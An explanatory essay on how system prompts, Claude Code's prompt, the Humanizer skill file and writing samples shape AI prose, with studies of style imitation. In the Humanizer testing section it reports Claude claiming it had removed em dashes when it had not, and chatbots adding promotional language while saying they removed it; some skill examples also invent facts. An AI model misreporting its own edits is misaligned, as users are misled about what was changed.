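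On 30 October Anthropic added a longer passage on prose to Opus 5's prompt. It instructs Claude to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", in short, direct sentences. Claude is also told to avoid asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" constructions, sentences that build up to a reveal after a colon, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Much of the rest of the prompt still contains em dashes, which may slightly weaken the instruction, since a model also picks up style from its context.

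### Whether the rules list a model's bad habits

In May 2025, commenting on the Claude 4 prompt, Willison wrote that a system prompt can often be read as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do". Readers might naturally go further and assume that Anthropic drops a rule once training has removed the habit.

Some rules are so specific that they seem to be corrections to what a particular model wrote. In Opus 4.8's prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to call users "sweetheart" or use other pet names. No other prompt in the table contains this rule, so presumably Opus 4.8 or a test version of it had used pet names. The switch from "straightforward" to "actually" for the same model also looks like a response to its writing habits.

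The two November prompts offer better evidence. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that Anthropic was still revising the older model's prompt, since it had added the same guidance on children's medicine that appears in Opus 5's. But it did not add a ban on "genuinely", and it kept rules on lists and emojis that are stricter than Opus 5's. So Anthropic doesn't apply one house style to every model. Opus 4.7 may have rarely written "genuinely", or Anthropic may have had little interest in polishing the style of a model it was about to replace.

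Independent counts are available for one habit, the use of dashes. Arena's counts show that Opus 5 used many dashes in its chat replies, so the October rule addresses a real habit. But Anthropic released Opus 5 in July without a rule about dashes, and for three months the prompt didn't address one of the model's most conspicuous habits. The absence of a rule is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the habit.

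Opus 5 kept its name, and presumably its weights, so the October rule can't reflect a change in how the model wrote. Anthropic had changed its mind about what to correct. By then it had released Opus 5.5, which hardly needs such a rule. Anthropic used the October passage to correct a model it had already trained, as OpenAI did with its line about goblins.

A rule can disappear for reasons unrelated to training. Anthropic may have decided to rely more on the model's judgement, which would explain the looser list rule in July. It may also have moved an instruction to an unpublished part of the prompt. Some rules come from outside events. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new passage against reproducing song lyrics, which Willison suspects is connected to a lawsuit by two music publishers that made the news within days of the change. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1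 System Prompt*, interprets the changes more broadly, as a response to both the models and the products, which keep changing.

The history of "genuinely" fits the habit theory only if the habit went away and came back twice in about five months. That is possible, because each model has its own training. The same history could also have arisen if different people prepared the prompts, or if Anthropic removed the line to see whether anyone would complain.

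Anthropic publishes no counts of these words with and without the rules, so the public record doesn't show whether the rules change how often the models use them. Outsiders could test this on models that are still available by sending the same requests with the full published prompt and with the sentence about "genuinely" removed, then counting the word in both sets of replies. Running the test on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would show whether Anthropic left the rule out for the model that didn't need it.

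### Why one model writes differently in different places

Users of Claude's app never see the model's default style, because the app always includes Anthropic's system prompt. Developers who use the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model, start without that prompt and can write their own or use none. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the current index to the published prompts, states that updates to them do not apply to the API. Opus 5 therefore has no instruction to avoid "genuinely" when used through the API, unless the developer adds one.

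The app also sends text that Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it keeps private.

Willison found another unpublished part in September. The published Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, yet the model could describe in detail when to use the tool. When he asked where this came from, the model answered that the core prompt was followed by blocks of text about individual features, including memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own context, but it is very unlikely that the model produced the tool's rules by guessing.

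These blocks can affect style even if they concern something else. For instance, instructions on citing web pages may well change how a reply introduces a fact. The user's saved preferences also apply.

A sudden change in Claude's prose may mean that a different model is replying. According to Opus 5's prompt, Anthropic redirects some requests from Fable to Opus 5 as a safety measure, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users can also switch models mid-conversation.

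Coding tools have their own system prompts. Willison notes that the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is unpublished. Claude Code also uses instructions that the user keeps in a project file called CLAUDE.md. So Opus 5 can give a programmer terse notes in Claude Code and warmer, fuller paragraphs in the app.

### Preset styles and personalities

Users who don't want to write instructions can choose a ready-made style. The "style" feature in Claude's app has included Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets, and users can also add their own styles. OpenAI calls its ChatGPT presets personalities, and they have included Friendly, Efficient, Candid and Nerdy.

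A preset can work through context alone, as a paragraph of instructions the company wrote in advance. It can also involve training that changes the model's weights, as with OpenAI's Nerdy personality, whose training reward led to the goblins.

### Cutting Claude Code's prompt by 80%

On 24 July 2026, the date of the first Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of its technical staff, explains why.

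Many of the old rules were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models. One was to write no comments in code (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores) by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some requests, because complicated code may need a longer explanation and some users want one. Anthropic accepted this because the older models' comments were often incorrect. The new prompt has a more general instruction, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", which also covers how many comments to write.

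The new rule replaces a fixed limit with an instruction to match the code already in the file. A writer could do the same with prose by asking for a paragraph that fits the ones around it. This only works if the surrounding text is good and the model can judge what fits.

Rules also contradicted each other. Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code and found single requests that combined conflicting instructions from the system prompt, skill files and user, such as to add documentation "as appropriate" and to write no comments at all. Shihipar writes that Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so.

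His objection to examples concerns instructions for using tools. Anthropic used to recommend giving Claude examples of how to call a tool, but found that examples narrow what the newest models try. It now prefers to design tools whose settings make their use clear.

Examples can have a similar effect on prose, as Willison found by accident. Anthropic had included a sample exchange in Fable 5.1's prompt to illustrate the ban on drawing famous characters. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl with a comet tail instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, the model offered the same axolotl in almost the same words, with "blazing" in place of "grinding". This is an extreme case because his request matched the sample exactly, but it shows how readily a model may copy an example meant only to illustrate a rule.

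Anthropic also moved some material, such as instructions for reviewing code, out of the prompt and into skill files.

The company reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after the cut, but that result doesn't show that Claude's explanations or comments read as well as before. Anthropic also didn't apply the lesson everywhere, since three months later it was adding new bans on phrases and punctuation to Opus 5's prompt in the app. Both decisions can be right, because a model with good judgement about code may still be unable to recognize its own verbal habits as unusual.

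### Long conversations and conflicting requests

A system prompt comes at the start of the context, so it gets further from the model's latest reply as a conversation grows. In the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". To counteract this, it could attach a reminder to the end of the user's message, just before the model's reply. That position might help because, according to Shihipar, earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of their context than at the start, and some needed instructions repeated.

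Anthropic still lists the reminder in its November 2026 prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The reminder was absent from Opus 4.8's list in May but returned in Fable 5's two weeks later. Shihipar writes that Anthropic could delete repeated instructions from Claude Code's prompt for the newest models. This suggests that those models retain instructions better, although he gives no figures.

It is easy to mistake ordinary failures for forgetting. Suppose a model breaks a style rule in 2% of its replies, at the same rate from first to last. The chance of at least one lapse in 50 replies is

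1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

A user will then probably see the rule hold for a while and break later, even though the model hasn't forgotten it. Evidence of forgetting would have to show that the rate of lapses per reply rises as the conversation gets longer. The rate plausibly does rise for style, because lapses stay in the context, and one reply full of bullet points makes another more likely.

Most of Claude's style rules are defaults that make exceptions for user requests, which reduces conflicts between users and the system prompt. Claude uses lists, emojis or swearing if the user asks, and should always comply with a request to avoid bullet points or bold type. Rules on other subjects are firmer. For example, Claude should keep refusing to provide song lyrics even when the user rewords the request. The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" has no exception, so it is unclear what Claude should do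 if a user wants a character in a story to say one of them.

Anthropic has made one such comparison, for safety. It tested Opus 5 on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, and through the API without a system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better with the instructions, both in single exchanges and in conversations of several turns, so a system prompt can still have an effect after the first reply. Models may follow style rules less reliably, because companies also train them to refuse harmful requests. Safety instructions therefore reinforce trained behaviour, while a ban on a word the model often uses has to change it.

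## The Humanizer skill file built from Wikipedia's list of signs

Users can also load style rules that others have written. A popular set is Humanizer, a skill file for editing text. Most of its rules come from a list of signs that Wikipedia volunteers compiled to help find machine-written articles. The developer Siqi Chen wrote Humanizer for Claude Code, and an early version covered 24 of the signs. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, dates the project to 18 January 2026. By late August it had about 72,100 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Humanizer* (2026).

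### Why Wikipedia's volunteers compiled the list

WikiProject AI Cleanup is a group of Wikipedia editors who look for unsourced and badly written machine text in the encyclopedia. They started in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, founding member Ilyas Lebleu says a few editors had noticed a lot of unnatural, clearly machine-made prose. The group collected typical phrases in an essay, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/AI catchphrases*, and later published the much longer "Signs of AI writing".

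Most entries in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing include words to watch for, an explanation and passages from real edits. Many describe features of style, such as claims of importance, promotional adjectives and "-ing" clauses at the ends of sentences. Others have little to do with prose, such as references to sources that don't exist.

The volunteers attribute many of the stylistic signs to regression to the mean. A model tends to replace an unusual fact with a statement that would fit many subjects, so "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become the grander but less informative "a revolutionary titan of industry".

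The Wikipedia volunteers who wrote the guide call it "descriptive, not prescriptive" and leave advice on what to avoid to Wikipedia's style manual. People also use these patterns, because models learned them from people. In the October 2025 wording quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), the volunteers wrote that the list "is not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation" and that people could still use em dashes.

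They also warn editors against treating the signs as the problem to fix, because that "could just make detection harder". An earlier wording, which beSpacific's *Wikipedia* reproduces, adds that well-polished machine text may lack the surface defects but probably still has the deeper problems.

In one of the guide's examples, an edit about a restaurant in Adelaide mentioned news coverage "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue", and the reference for that sentence did not exist. Cutting the "underscoring" clause would have improved the prose but left the false reference in the article.

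Chen turned this descriptive list into instructions. They are much better suited to someone editing their own draft, who knows whether the facts are right and may only want to remove an inflated clause, than to a machine-written encyclopedia article. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for translation and for copyediting one's own text.

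### How a skill file reaches the model

A skill is a folder that contains a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format, and other companies' tools now use it. SKILL.md begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, and the rest is ordinary text under headings. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software puts only the headers into the model's context in advance. The model loads the body of a skill when a task matches its description, and can then open the other files if it needs them.

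According to Humanizer's 60-word description, the model should use the skill when editing or reviewing text to make it sound more natural. Once the body of the skill file is loaded, it works like any other instruction in the context.

The main advantage over a system prompt is cost. Suppose a user has n skills, with headers of d tokens and bodies of b tokens, and a conversation uses k of them. The skills take up

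n·d + k·b

tokens of context, whereas putting all the bodies in the system prompt would take n·b. Gao and colleagues found a median length of 1,678 tokens among 13,206 software-engineering skills from a public registry. With 20 skills of that length, headers of 100 tokens (an assumed figure) and one skill in use, the total is 3,678 tokens, compared with 33,560 for the system prompt.

Loading the skill on demand saves nothing if the user wants its rules to apply to every reply. The model may also fail to identify a task that calls for the skill, and so not load it.

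Skills are easy to share because anyone can copy the folder into another project or tool, but the copies can miss later corrections. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 software-engineering skills in GitHub projects back to the registry. About three quarters were almost identical to the original when the project adopted them, and 53% never changed afterwards. For 40% of those unchanged copies, the original had since received an update.

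### Common faults in skill files

Skill files vary widely in quality because the format sets few requirements for the body. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) checked 238 popular files against 26 recommendations collected from 29 online guides to writing skills. The average file broke 10.5 of the recommendations, and only one file broke none. Of the files, 94% did nothing to discourage the model from finding reasons to skip a required step, 69% had no step for checking the result, and 34% gave no examples. The researchers followed 142 of the files over time and found no sign that their authors were correcting these faults.

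Hong and colleagues measured departures from popular advice but did not test whether those departures make a skill work worse. They used a language model to find most of the faults, and about a fifth of the faults it flagged were false positives. The other research they summarize still gives reason for caution about skills. In one benchmark of 86 tasks, carefully chosen skills could help substantially but very unevenly. In another, on software engineering, many skills helped little, and some made results worse when their advice conflicted with the project.

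Humanizer is better than most by the standards of those guides. It includes plenty of examples, requires a check of the result, and instructs the model to ask the user for missing facts.

### What Humanizer contains

Most of *Humanizer* (version 2.9.1) is a catalogue of 33 patterns. A typical entry lists words to watch for, describes the problem in a sentence or two, and gives a passage before and after editing. Many of the "before" passages come from Wikipedia's guide, which has real examples of machine text but no rewrites. The skill file adds the "after" passages, which show the model what to produce.

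The user can also supply a sample of their writing. The model should match the sample's sentence lengths, vocabulary and punctuation, even where these conflict with the catalogue. Without a sample, it must remove every em dash and en dash.

Humanizer has the model write a draft, briefly identify what still makes it look obviously machine-written, and then revise it. In Boggia's experiments, a separate editing pass reduced "not X but Y" constructions more than a one-line instruction did, which offers some support for editing in a separate step.

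The catalogue has grown from 24 patterns to 29 in version 2.5.1, 33 in version 2.9.1 and 35 in version 2.11.0. Skill files usually grow. In the locally written skills that Gao and colleagues examined, additions outnumbered removals by about six to one. According to NewReleases' *Humanizer v2.11.0*, that release used plainer language to cut about 750 words from the file but kept all 35 patterns.

A long catalogue has drawbacks even when the model loads it only for editing. At several thousand words, the file is much longer than the median skill, and it fills the context with the phrases it is meant to remove. An editor needs to know what to look for, but the same list would be riskier in a prompt for new writing, since naming a forbidden word can make the model more likely to use it.

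### The Statistical Institute of Catalonia, rewritten twice

The catalogue's first example is about the founding of the Statistical Institute of Catalonia in 1989. The "before" text calls this "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain", then places it in a broader movement to decentralise administration and improve regional governance.

Version 2.5.1 of Chen's *Humanizer*, which the makers of the AI tool Hermes Agent adapted, replaces all this with a sentence saying the institute was founded "to collect and publish regional statistics independently from Spain's national statistics office". Version 2.9.1 instead says the founding was "part of a wider decentralization of administrative functions in Spain".

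| Claim | Before | After, version 2.5.1 | After, version 2.9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1989 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pivotal for regional statistics | yes | no | no |
| Part of a decentralisation across Spain | yes | no | yes |
| Decentralisation meant to improve governance | yes | no | no |
| Collects and publishes statistics | no | yes | no |
| Independent of the national statistics office | no | yes | no |

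The earlier rewrite is more informative because it explains what the institute does, but that explanation isn't in the text the model is supposed to be editing. The fuller passage in Wikipedia's guide mentions "regional statistical independence", in a sentence the skill file leaves out, though it doesn't mention a national statistics office. The added details may well be true, but a model that followed the example would have to supply details like these from memory or by guessing.

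The later rewrite adds nothing and cuts the passage from 40 words to 19. It also drops the aim of improving governance. Few readers would miss that claim, but version 2.9.1 requires the model to keep every claim in the original.

A rewrite that keeps to the original can still repeat a false claim. Wikipedia's volunteers list claims about broader trends among the signs of AI writing, and an encyclopedia editor would want a source for the claim about decentralisation. Removing the inflated language around that claim makes it look more trustworthy, although nobody has checked it.

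Other rewrites in version 2.5.1 contain more obvious inventions. One replaces a vague statement about what experts believe about a river with a finding from a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Another dates a company's uncertain founding to 1994, "according to its registration documents". The longest example is an essay on programming tools. The first draft of the rewrite cites a Google study and reports the experiences of two named programmers, none of which appear in the original. According to the review step, such people and studies can look made up, and the final version omits them. But it keeps an equally unsupported first-person account of accepting faulty code.

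These invented details result from the problem the volunteers describe. If a model has replaced "the inventor of the train-coupling device" with "a titan of industry", an editor who sees only the new phrase can't recover the original fact. The editor can ask for the fact, write a plain phrase such as "an industrialist", or make something up. An instruction to prefer specific details, without a rule against adding facts, pushes the model towards making something up.

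Version 2.9.1 has such a rule, which forbids adding any fact, name, number, date, quotation or citation that isn't in the source. It allows a more specific claim only if the detail comes from the source or the user. The review step also has a second question, about whether the rewrite has added anything of this kind. The river example now says only that researchers and conservationists study the river for its unusual characteristics.

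A few examples still break the rule. The rewrite of a passage on Somali food adds that camel meat is a delicacy and that pasta is especially common in the south. Another rewrite changes a gallery's "over 3,000 square feet" to exactly 3,000. Models can copy examples closely, as Fable 5.1 did with Anthropic's axolotl, so these examples may weaken the rule. Old mistakes also survive in shared copies of the file. The Hermes copy has the version 2.5.1 examples, including the first Catalonia rewrite.

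### Testing the file

A Tech Brew reporter tried the skill within days of its release and described the results in *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026). Claude first wrote about 50 words on a topic of its choice, which was AI reshaping industries while governments struggle to regulate it. It then edited the paragraph with Humanizer and wrote that it had used more concrete language, removed filler such as "rapid advancement" and added some personality with the phrase "pretty much everything". The reporter thought the result still sounded unnatural, and a detector still labelled it as machine-written.

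Claude also said it had replaced the em dashes, but it had not. Similarly, Wikipedia's volunteers have found that chatbots often add promotional language during a rewrite while claiming to have removed it. Users therefore need to compare the original with the rewrite rather than rely on the model's summary of its edits. Version 2.9.1 requires a final scan for dashes, but the model does the scan itself and could make the same mistake again.

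A test on one paragraph is weak evidence of how the skill performs in general, especially since this paragraph contained no names, numbers or events. Claude had no details to replace the vague statements with, and removing them would have left almost nothing. The same file might be more useful to someone with something specific to report.

In a controlled evaluation, the same model would edit many different kinds of drafts, once with the skill and once with a short request for plainer prose, starting from the original each time. Readers would compare the two versions without knowing which was which, and someone would check every fact against the original. The short request is a useful comparison because a capable model may make most of the same improvements without a long list of signs.

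### Formal prose and human habits

Humanizer can damage prose that was already fine. Version 2.5.1 treated neutral reporting as a fault and listed "Reads like a Wikipedia article or press release" among the signs of soulless writing. Its instructions were to write in an opinionated voice unless the user supplied a writing sample. Opinions and asides don't belong in a contract or a reference article, including the encyclopedia articles that the list of signs was meant to protect.

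Version 2.9.1 allows added personality only in blog posts, essays and similar writing, and treats plain neutrality as the correct voice for encyclopedic, technical and legal texts. It also keeps hyphens in compounds that come before a noun. To make text look more human, the earlier version changed "high-quality, data-driven report" to "high quality, data driven report", on the grounds that people hyphenate inconsistently, but this made the text less correct.

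Some people naturally write with these patterns. The University of Calgary points out that marketers, comedians and novelists have long used groups of three, and that words such as "highlighting" can carry real meaning in an academic paper. Version 2.9.1 of Humanizer lists features that don't indicate machine writing on their own, including perfect grammar, formal vocabulary and a single em dash. It advises looking for clusters of signs and preserving unusual details, mixed feelings and self-corrections.

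The rules don't fully follow this advice. The file calls em dashes alone weak evidence, but it removes all of them unless the user supplies a sample. It treats curly quotation marks much the same way, even though many word processors insert them automatically. The skill can therefore remove harmless habits from a person's own draft.

Mistaken suspicion does more harm when someone uses the signs to accuse a writer. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time when judging whether articles were machine-written. It concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That is roughly right only if about half of the pages the expert checks are machine-written. If 100 out of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and the expert is 90% accurate on both kinds, the expert will tag 90 machine-written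 pages and 90 human ones, so half of the accusations will be false.

### One file and many writers

If many people edit with the same file, their writing may become more alike. Tech Brew raises the possibility that chatbots all instructed to avoid the same words and constructions could develop a new recognisable style. Humanizer has many users, and people tend to adopt skills without changing them. Claude Marketplaces also lists several similar skills, including stop-slop, which has about 20,000 installations.

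Some of the advice for sounding human in one version of Humanizer became a sign of machine writing in a later one. Version 2.5.1 recommended short, punchy sentences and gave "I genuinely don't know how to feel about this one" as an example of lively writing. One of its finished rewrites contains the fragments "Not everything. Definitely not architecture." Version 2.9.1 lists runs of dramatic fragments as a pattern to remove, along with fake-candid openers such as "Honestly?". Anthropic has also told several Claude models to avoid "genuinely", which appears in the version 2.5.1 example.

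According to Claude Marketplaces, the August rewrite of the skill puts structural patterns such as staged contrasts and one-line closers first, because word habits change with every model release. This may keep the catalogue useful for longer, but users will still be removing the same things from their texts.

The optional writing sample is a better answer to this objection, since it gives the model a particular person's habits to imitate. The sample overrides even the ban on em dashes, so the model should use them about as often as the writer does. Users who don't provide a sample all get the same defaults.

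### Checking drafts with fixed rules

A writer can also check a draft with ordinary software that searches for fixed patterns. It gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. If it only marks passages, it can't add facts to the draft.

Fixed rules work best when the pattern is easy to define. A program can find every em dash in a document and will never report that it has removed one when it hasn't. Stylistic patterns are harder to define. A rule that marks every comma followed by a word ending in "-ing" would catch ", marking a pivotal moment" in the Catalonia passage, but it would also catch ", including". Boggia's program for finding "not X but Y" also flagged ordinary contrasts.

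Hong and colleagues found a similar division when they looked for faults in skill files. Simple scripts could detect five of the 26 faults, such as an overlong description, while the other 21 required a language model to interpret the text. For prose, a script could find dashes and listed words, and a model could look for inflated claims or a conclusion that adds nothing.

A skill can combine the two, because its folder can include scripts for the model to run. About 14% of the registry skills in Gao and colleagues' sample had a folder for scripts. Hong and colleagues judged that 66% of the files they checked lacked a script for work that a script would do better. Humanizer's final search for dashes is an obvious candidate for a script. Users who want to do all the rewriting themselves can choose a tool that only reports what it finds. Claude Marketplaces lists one skill with such a mode,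 avoid-ai-writing.

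## Imitating a particular writer from samples in the prompt

To get prose in a particular person's style, a user can paste some of that person's writing into the prompt and ask the model to match it. Humanizer accepts such a sample when it edits, and chatbots accept one when they write new text. The user then doesn't have to describe the style, which few people could do in much detail even for their own.

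### Samples and famous names

The beginning of a document is good evidence of how the rest will read. A model learns to use that evidence during pre-training, and samples in a prompt work the same way, without changing the weights. In a simplified picture, the output is a mixture of the styles that the model has learned:

P(next token | samples) ≈ Σ_s P(next token | style s) · P(style s | samples)

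Suppose a model signs off an email with "Cheers" 5% of the time in its default style and 60% of the time in an informal British one. If the prompt has no samples and the model gives 90% of the weight to its default style and 10% to the British one, it signs off with "Cheers" about 10% of the time. If adding samples reverses those weights, that rises to about 55%.

A famous author's name in the prompt can change a model's style without any samples. The training data probably includes the author's books, along with reviews and parodies of them, so the model associates the name with a detailed style. For an unknown person, the model has only the samples to work from. If those are informal emails by a British writer, it may produce a typical informal British email instead of one in that person's style.

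Models can imitate a writer poorly even when the writer is famous. WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors* describes a project in which Mark Twain was the exception. Zeng and Nini (2026) point out in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that tests on famous authors are also hard to interpret, because the model may have memorised some of the author's sentences.

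### ChatGPT stops imitating named authors

In July 2026 ChatGPT began to decline many requests to imitate a particular writer. When Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT replied that it could not write in King's "exact style or closely imitate his distinctive voice", and offered an original piece built on "small-town dread" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*). When Fast Company asked for writing in John Steinbeck's style, ChatGPT went on to write its own 750-word story about the Depression (Hajdari, 2026, *Copyright win*).

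It isn't clear which authors the restriction covers. On 15 July the research outlet No Latency reported that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July Ars Technica was getting refusals for Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway too. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) concludes that OpenAI now draws the line at authors still in copyright. That would explain why ChatGPT cited copyright when it refused to imitate Agatha Christie in Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, and why it still imitated Shakespeare and Marlowe in Keverenge's test. But it wouldn't explain the refusals for Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose books have long been out of copyright.

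OpenAI has given no explanation. It did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment, and its published rules for model behaviour contain nothing on imitating authors in text. Authors and publishers are suing the company for training ChatGPT on their books, and one complaint cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. US copyright law protects particular wording, not general style, but an imitation can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to the original.

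When No Latency asked other companies' chatbots to imitate living authors, Gemini complied outright, Claude and Copilot complied with caveats, and Perplexity refused. Hajdari suggests that ChatGPT users may still get a similar result by describing an author's style without naming the author.

### Scoring an imitation

Researchers usually score imitations with an authorship embedding, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. A widely used one, LUAR-MUD, produces 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that texts by the same person get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity:

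similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose each text is represented by a vector of two numbers. One email by Ana has the vector (1, 0), another has (0.8, 0.6), and a chatbot's imitation has (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two texts is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Ana's second email scores 0.8 against her first, and the imitation scores 0.6.

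A score of 0.6 has to be compared with the scores of real texts, and does not mean that the imitation is 60% right. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured such scores in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using product reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person had an average similarity of 0.80, and two by different people 0.63. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was about 0.74. If Ana's texts were reviews of this kind, the imitation would be slightly less similar to her writing than the average stranger's review.

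The reference values also change with the kind of text. For short personal pieces such as apologies and wedding vows, two texts by the same person average only 0.70, which is below the cut-off for reviews.

Embeddings make many mistakes on short texts. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LUAR-MUD could match a text to the one by the same author among 81 others. It ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. A high similarity score also doesn't mean that the writing is good. Researchers need human readers to judge that, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) showed them work by models and trained writers.

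### Editing a model's draft into one's own voice

Baumler and colleagues studied whether people can put their own style back into a model's draft. They recruited 100 people online and kept the 81 who finished the study and edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six of eight writing tasks in which personal style matters, such as a eulogy or a letter of apology, and supplied details for each. Participants wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted about 150 words from their details, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

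Editing moved the drafts only partway toward the participants' own style. On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, the drafts' similarity to the participant's own writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, while their similarity to the model's writing fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were therefore still much closer to the model's writing than to the participant's. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the participant's unaided writing.

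The participants did not notice this gap. They rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the embedding's scores (r = 0.24). Fifty-eight said they would prefer to edit a draft when writing such texts in future, 20 would prefer to write alone and three would use the draft as it was.

Participants mostly corrected conspicuous features. Their edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and they removed 23% of the em dashes. They changed "assistance" to "help" and American spellings to British ones. But they rarely changed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the drafts and almost absent from their own writing.

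Perhaps people don't know their own style very well, or perhaps the embedding measures habits they don't consider part of it. The study can't settle this. It may also underestimate how well the editing worked, because the embedding compared each edited text with only two samples, both written for other tasks. Nobody showed the texts to the participants' friends or relatives, who might be better judges than the writer or the software.

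### Giving the model a sample on the same tasks

In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) reused the data to test newer models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each participant's details and one of the two texts the participant had written alone. The models then wrote all four pieces from scratch. The researchers scored these pieces against the participant's other unaided text, which the models never saw.

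| Text | Average similarity to the held-back text |
|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.498 |
| Draft edited by the participant | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with one sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 with one sample | 0.649 |
| The participant's other unaided text | 0.701 |

The participants' edits closed about 24% of the gap between the o4-mini draft and a real text by the same participant, while the two models closed 71% and 74%. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the participant's own edit on 79% of the tasks.

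This doesn't mean that the models could reproduce the participants' voices better than the participants could, because the participants had to repair a draft in somebody else's style, while the models started from scratch with a sample in the prompt. Maier and colleagues also didn't test the newer models without a sample, so it is impossible to say how much the sample contributed to the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from the newer models' default style, which may be closer to human writing than o4-mini's.

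The models' advantage over the human edits did not come mainly from copying. In a first version of the experiment, the researchers showed the models both unaided texts and scored the results against those same texts, which rewards reusing phrases. Holding one text back reduced the advantage, but most of it remained.

### Emails, blogs and reviews by ordinary people

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests, with more than 40,000 texts per model. It used news articles, emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 people. A model received a summary of a real text and five other samples by its author, and had to write the text in that author's style. In a comparison run, it received only the summary. Software trained on the authors' real writing then picked the five most likely authors for each generated text. The table shows how often the right person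 was among the five for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Genre | Possible authors | No samples | Five samples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 150 | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 100 | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The samples helped in every genre, but forum and blog posts still scored far below real texts. The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the software attributed 88% of the articles to the right journalist even when the model had seen none of that journalist's work. This is presumably because each journalist covers particular subjects and the summary revealed the subject.

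Wang and colleagues tried two, four, six, eight and ten samples, and the number made little difference to the scores. Samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For emails, the share with the right author among the top five fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of a writer's range. A user with a few varied samples would probably gain little by collecting more.

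To keep topic from affecting the results, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text, by an unrelated person, in the style of each target author. They tested emails, text messages and tweets with four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence with an example, and another had the model first write a checklist of the target's habits. None of the prompts produced imitations that reliably passed established authorship checks. Some methods rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected real texts by other people. The imitations were easy to rule out partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers.

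In a second test in Wang's study, software that compares pairs of texts accepted 96% of the emails Gemini wrote from samples as the work of the right author, and 86% of those it wrote without samples. Much of the apparent success therefore came from the content, so the 96% figure contradicts Zeng and Nini less than it seems to.

Academic essays may be easier to imitate. Zeng and Nini cite work by Jemama and Kumar in which models successfully imitated essay writers from a few examples.

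Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also have trouble. Gupta and Ishihara tested six, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Most of the models did poorly, even with explicit guidance on what to imitate. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but the researchers found that it had reused phrases and whole sentences from the samples, far more than people repeat themselves. Their score compares the imitation with the samples, so copying improves it. Reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate, but an unusual style made no reliable difference.

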